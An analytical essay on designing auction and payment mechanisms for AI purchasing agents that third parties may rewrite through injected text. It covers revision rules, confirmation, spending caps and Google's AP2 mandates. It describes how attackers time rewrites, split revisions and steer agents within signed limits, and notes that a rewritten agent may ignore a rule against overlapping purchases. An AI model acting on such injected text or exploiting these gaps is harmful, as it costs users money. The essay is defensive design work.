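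The designer can still work out which rule fails less often. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a third party rewrites the agent before its first report, and *p*₂ the probability that this happens between the first report and the deadline. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the chances that the user repairs each kind of rewrite in time. If we ignore the rare cases with two rewrites, the wrong report counts with probability *p*₁ under the first-report rule and *p*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *r*₂) under the last-report rule. The last-report rule is therefore safer only when

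*p*₁*r*₁ > *p*₂(1 − *r*₂)

Suppose the early and late rewrites each have a probability of 2%, and users repair half of the early ones and a fifth of the late ones. The first-report rule then fails 2% of the time and the last-report rule 2.6%. An attacker who knows that the last report counts will wait until just before the deadline, when the user has no time to repair the rewrite, so *r*₂ will be close to zero.

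The first-report rule gives participants a reason to wait. If firm A expects an inspector's report on Thursday, it will hold back its bid until then, and its agent will keep reading outsiders' text while it waits. Closing the bidding soon after publishing the listing would reduce this exposure, but some bidders would have to bid without the inspector's report.

A designer who accepts revisions should also keep them secret until the deadline. If the participants in Myerson's sale could see each other's provisional reports and then revise their own, the seller could gain by lying even without a third party.

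### Confirmation by the user

The user's confirmation gives the designer information that the agent's reports don't contain. For this to work, software outside the agent has to show the user the actual change, for example "maximum bid: from 10 to 50". If the agent writes the message itself, a rewritten agent could describe the change as a routine price update.

User approval works better against some rewrites than others. A user knows whether they want to win at any cost, so they can easily reject a change caused by an injected order. But they may not know whether the machine has a cracked spindle, so if they read the same forged inspection report as the agent, they will probably approve the lower bid.

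The designer also needs a rule for users who don't answer. The natural default is to keep the old report, since otherwise a third party could change it while the user is asleep. But some honest corrections will then arrive too late. Asking users to confirm the first report as well would protect them against early rewrites, but it would also interrupt every user, not just those whose agents want to change something.

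### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied a similar choice for people who don't trust their own future decisions. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) model a person who will divide a sum of money *y* between immediate spending *c* and saving *k*. The person can choose beforehand which divisions to allow, but doesn't yet know their need for immediate spending, *θ*, which nobody else will ever observe.

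When setting the rules, the person wants to maximise the average of *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the benefit of spending now and later. When the time comes to spend, the person instead maximises *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), with *β* between 0 and 1. A lower *β* means a stronger temptation to spend now. The best rule would allow every division if *β* were 1, and only one if the person knew *θ* in advance.

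Amador and colleagues treat this as a mechanism in which the later self reports *θ*. Honesty requires

*θU*(*c*(*θ*)) + *βW*(*k*(*θ*)) ≥ *θU*(*c*(*θ′*)) + *βW*(*k*(*θ′*))

for every true need *θ* and every false report *θ′*. The tempted preferences determine what the person reports, while the earlier preferences determine how good the result is. A rewritten agent's effective preferences and its user's preferences divide the work in the same way.

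Suppose *U* and *W* are logarithms, *β* is 0.8, and *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The earlier self wants to spend a share *θ*/(*θ* + 1) of the money, which is never more than 60%. The tempted self wants to spend *θ*/(*θ* + 0.8), which can reach 65%. Whenever *θ* is above 1.2, the tempted self wants to spend more than 60%, which the earlier self would never want, so there is no reason to allow it.

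The best rule is stricter still, limiting spending to 55.6%, which constrains the person whenever *θ* is above 1. The average need in those cases is 1.25, for which the earlier self would choose 55.6%. Below the limit, the person chooses freely and overspends somewhat. With a need of 0.8, for instance, they spend 50% instead of the ideal 44%. The earlier self accepts this because a tighter limit would also stop the person from spending more when they really need to.

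Limiting spending to 55.6% is the same as requiring savings of at least 44.4%. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum-savings rule like this one is the full solution exactly when

*G*(*θ*) = *F*(*θ*) + *θ*(1 − *β*)*f*(*θ*)

never decreases as *θ* rises to the point where the limit starts to bind. Here *F*(*θ*) is the probability that the need is at most *θ*, and *f* is the density, which measures how common each level of need is.

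The density affects whether the designer can do better by also prohibiting a narrow range of spending levels in the middle. People who would have chosen a level in that range must move to one of its ends. Those who move down save more, which the earlier self welcomes, and those who move up save less. If high needs are much rarer than low ones, more people move down, and the prohibition is an improvement. With *β* at 0.8, the density can fall by up to 6% for each 1% increase in *θ* before the condition fails. With *β* at 0.5, the limit is 3%, so a simple minimum is more likely to be optimal when temptation is mild.

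In their *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results, but not its condition for a minimum-savings rule. They found that the best contract sometimes makes the person waste money in cases where the original results had ruled this out.

### When the temptation comes from an attacker

The model fits an AI agent in some respects. Amador and colleagues apply it to a government that wants to spend more than its citizens would like but knows more than they do about what public services are worth. The best constitution limits spending under the same condition. A user who sends an agent to buy something is in a position similar to that of the citizens. The solution also doesn't rely on fines or bonuses, which could become ineffective if the agent's preferences were rewritten.

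An attacker's rewrites differ from ordinary temptation in strength, frequency and direction. The spending limit in the example is calculated from a known *β* and tightens as *β* falls. Once *β* is 0.5 or less, the best rule fixes spending at 50%, which leaves the agent no choice. A designer who prepared for the strongest possible rewrite every time would therefore never let the agent choose.

But rewrites are usually rare. Suppose the agent serves its user faithfully 98% of the time, and otherwise spends as much as the rules allow. The best limit on spending is then 57.9%, slightly below the 60% maximum that a faithful agent would spend. This limit constrains a faithful agent only about 12% of the time. If rewrites happened 10% of the time, the best limit would be 55.7%. Without any limit, a rewritten agent could leave nothing for later, which counts as an infinite loss when *W* is a logarithm.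 A modest limit prevents this, with little loss when the agent is faithful.

This calculation works only if the rewrite rate is known. Amador and colleagues also let the strength of temptation vary at random, but they assume its bounds and distribution are known, so their version doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the rules either.

The model also assumes that temptation always leads to more spending. A third party may want the opposite, as when it persuades A's agent to bid 5, and a spending limit doesn't prevent this, so the designer also needs a lower limit. In an auction, the two limits could form a band around the last report the user confirmed, and the agent could revise its bid freely within that band.

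The band also has to work when changes last. In an earlier version of their paper, Amador and colleagues extended their results to any finite number of periods, provided that each period's need is independent of the others. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for a government facing persistent shocks, a situation closer to that of a firm that has just won a long contract.

### What a revision is worth

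A designer can compare the rules with a short calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that in each run of a mechanism the user's needs really change after the first report with probability 0.2, and that responding to the change is worth $5,000. Suppose also that a rewrite occurs after the first report with probability 0.02, and that a successful one costs the user $100,000.

Compared with making the first report binding, open revision gains the user 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average and loses 0.02 × 100 = 2, so binding is better by 1. The two rules would be equally good if the rewrite probability were 0.01.

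Now suppose the user must confirm each revision. Confirmation stops 90% of rewrites, lets every legitimate change through, and costs 0.1 per run on average in time and delay. The net gain is

1 − (0.1 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.7

Confirmation is now better than binding. It would remain so as long as it stopped more than 55% of the rewrites.

These figures leave out rewrites before the first report, which binding locks in. Suppose early rewrites are as common and as harmful as late ones, and users would repair half of them if they could. The chance to revise is then worth an additional 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. Open revision does as well as binding, and confirmation does better than binding by 1.7. A designer who measures only late rewrites will therefore underestimate the value of accepting revisions.

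### How the attacker responds

The 90% is a result against past attacks. Once the designer introduces confirmation, an attacker has reason to change tactics. The expected loss is

rewrite probability × share that gets past the user × cost of each success

and the attacker can try to raise any of the three. With confirmation, the loss starts at 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2. If the attacker makes any one of these numbers five times larger, the loss rises to 1 and the net gain of 0.7 becomes a loss of 0.1. If the attacker manages all three, the expected loss is 25.

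A cap limits how much an attacker can make the user lose with each success. If the mechanism rejects any revision that moves a bid more than 10 from the last confirmed figure, the user in a second-price auction can lose at most 10. If legitimate changes fit within the cap, a designer who uses it without requiring confirmation gains 1 − (0.02 × 10) = 0.8 relative to binding.

| Rule | Original attacks | Five times as many rewrites | Confirmation stops only 50% | Each success could cost five times as much |
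|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the first report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open revision | −1 | −9 | −1 | −9 |
| Confirmation | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Cap of 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cap of 10 and confirmation | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

*Average gain per run relative to binding the first report, in thousands of dollars, for rewrites after that report.*

Like other limits enforced outside the agent, the cap works just as well against new attacks, whereas the detection rate can fall. A designer with a limited budget may therefore do better to tighten the cap than to raise the detection rate from 90% to 95%. In the original setting, halving the share of rewrites that get past the user would increase the gain from confirmation by only 0.1, while adding the cap increases it by 0.18.

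An attacker could try to evade the cap with ten revisions of 10 each, so the mechanism should measure every revision from the last figure the user confirmed. Dakota, a vendor whose payment product is still in beta, has a rule for a related problem. Each merchant on an agent's list can have a separate budget, so adding a merchant would increase the total the agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone adds a merchant, but always allows removing one.

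A cap also blocks some honest changes. If half of the legitimate changes exceeded the cap, the gain from the cap alone would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, below the 0.7 from confirmation. The designer could instead accept small revisions automatically and ask the user to confirm large ones. If the large changes account for half the cost of confirmation, the net gain is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75.

At these figures, the attacker has no reason to prefer either size of revision. A small revision always works and causes the user a loss of 10, while a large one works 10% of the time and causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10 either way. This suggests that the threshold is too high if small revisions cause more expected harm than large ones. The designer should recheck the threshold whenever the detection rate changes, and should keep some upper limit even on revisions that the user confirms.

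Sending fewer revisions to the user may also improve the detection rate, since people who receive constant requests tend to approve them without reading. However, a cap on each user's loss doesn't limit the total loss across users. A third party who can take 10 from each of a thousand users has a strong motive to make many small changes, which users are less likely to notice.

### Signed purchase mandates

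Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies both binding and confirmation to online shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is still developing it. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, came out in April 2026.

The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A Payment Mandate covers what the agent pays, and the companies that handle the payment check it. Either kind can be closed, authorising one exact purchase, or open, setting limits on a purchase the agent will choose later.

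If the user is present, the agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it, including the items and the price. The agent then drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a Trusted Surface, a screen that shows them to the user and asks for approval. The Trusted Surface must run on deterministic software, without a language model. Once the user approves, the mandates are signed with either a credential held for the user or a key belonging to the agent's provider. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing that key.

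Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed order that changes if anyone alters the order. If the merchant raised the price afterwards, the order would no longer match the mandates. *AP2 Mandates*, the Universal Commerce Protocol's guide to using AP2, describes this as one signature covering another.

If the user will be absent, they approve open mandates before the agent starts shopping. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that an open mandate includes the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. The agent later assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits. If they don't recognise a limit, they must treat the check as failed.

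| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One exact purchase and payment | Limits on a later purchase and payment |
| When the user approves it | After the merchant signs the order | Before the agent starts shopping |
| Who authorises the final purchase | The user | The agent, using its own key |
| Closest rule | Confirmation | A binding first report, with choice inside its limits |

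The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include a range of amounts, permitted merchants and payment methods, a range of dates, and a total budget for repeated purchases. In one of its examples, the user allows a payment of up to $200 to a single merchant, and the permission expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a purchase for $199.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so AP2 relies on limits rather than on keeping agents safe from hostile text. A signed limit on the amount works like the spending cap on firm B's agent, and the payment companies enforce it.

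### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone authorised a purchase and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the user wanted it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested shopping agents built on AP2 and found that merchant-controlled text could influence what an agent bought while the purchase still passed every check. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reached the same general conclusion about AP2 version 0.2. They found no complete public deployment and had to build their own test system, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

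The remaining risk depends on whether the user is present. If the user is absent, a third party can still steer the agent's choice within the limits. An agent allowed to spend $200 might pay $199 for something worth $120, or for something the user has no use for. If the user is present, they see the exact order and can reject it, but they may not know that the agent passed over a better one.

An early rewrite can also affect the limits, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user approves. If a third party rewrites the agent's preferences before it drafts the mandate, the draft may allow too much spending or the wrong merchants. The user's approval on the Trusted Surface is then the main protection, and it works only if the user reads the terms. Once the user has signed, the merchant and the payment companies will enforce the third party's limits just as they would have enforced the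 user's.

Louck and colleagues also point out that limits protect the user only if whoever builds the mandate fills them in. AP2 makes these limits optional, so an auditor can't assume that a system using it has a spending cap. The auditor should inspect the mandates the system produces, then try a purchase outside the limits to see whether it goes through.

AP2 also tells agents not to sign several overlapping purchases under one open mandate, and says that payment companies may reject them. An agent whose preferences have been rewritten may ignore this instruction, so the designer should require payment companies to check for overlapping purchases and reject them.

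The user can limit the choices that a third party can exploit by setting the cap close to the expected price. If the item normally costs $120, a cap of $130 allows an overcharge of $10, compared with $80 under a cap of $200. For a more expensive purchase, the designer can require the agent to get the user's direct approval. The user can also make it harder to substitute something useless by listing acceptable items. But a user who lists only one item, at one price and from one merchant, has already done most of the agent's work.
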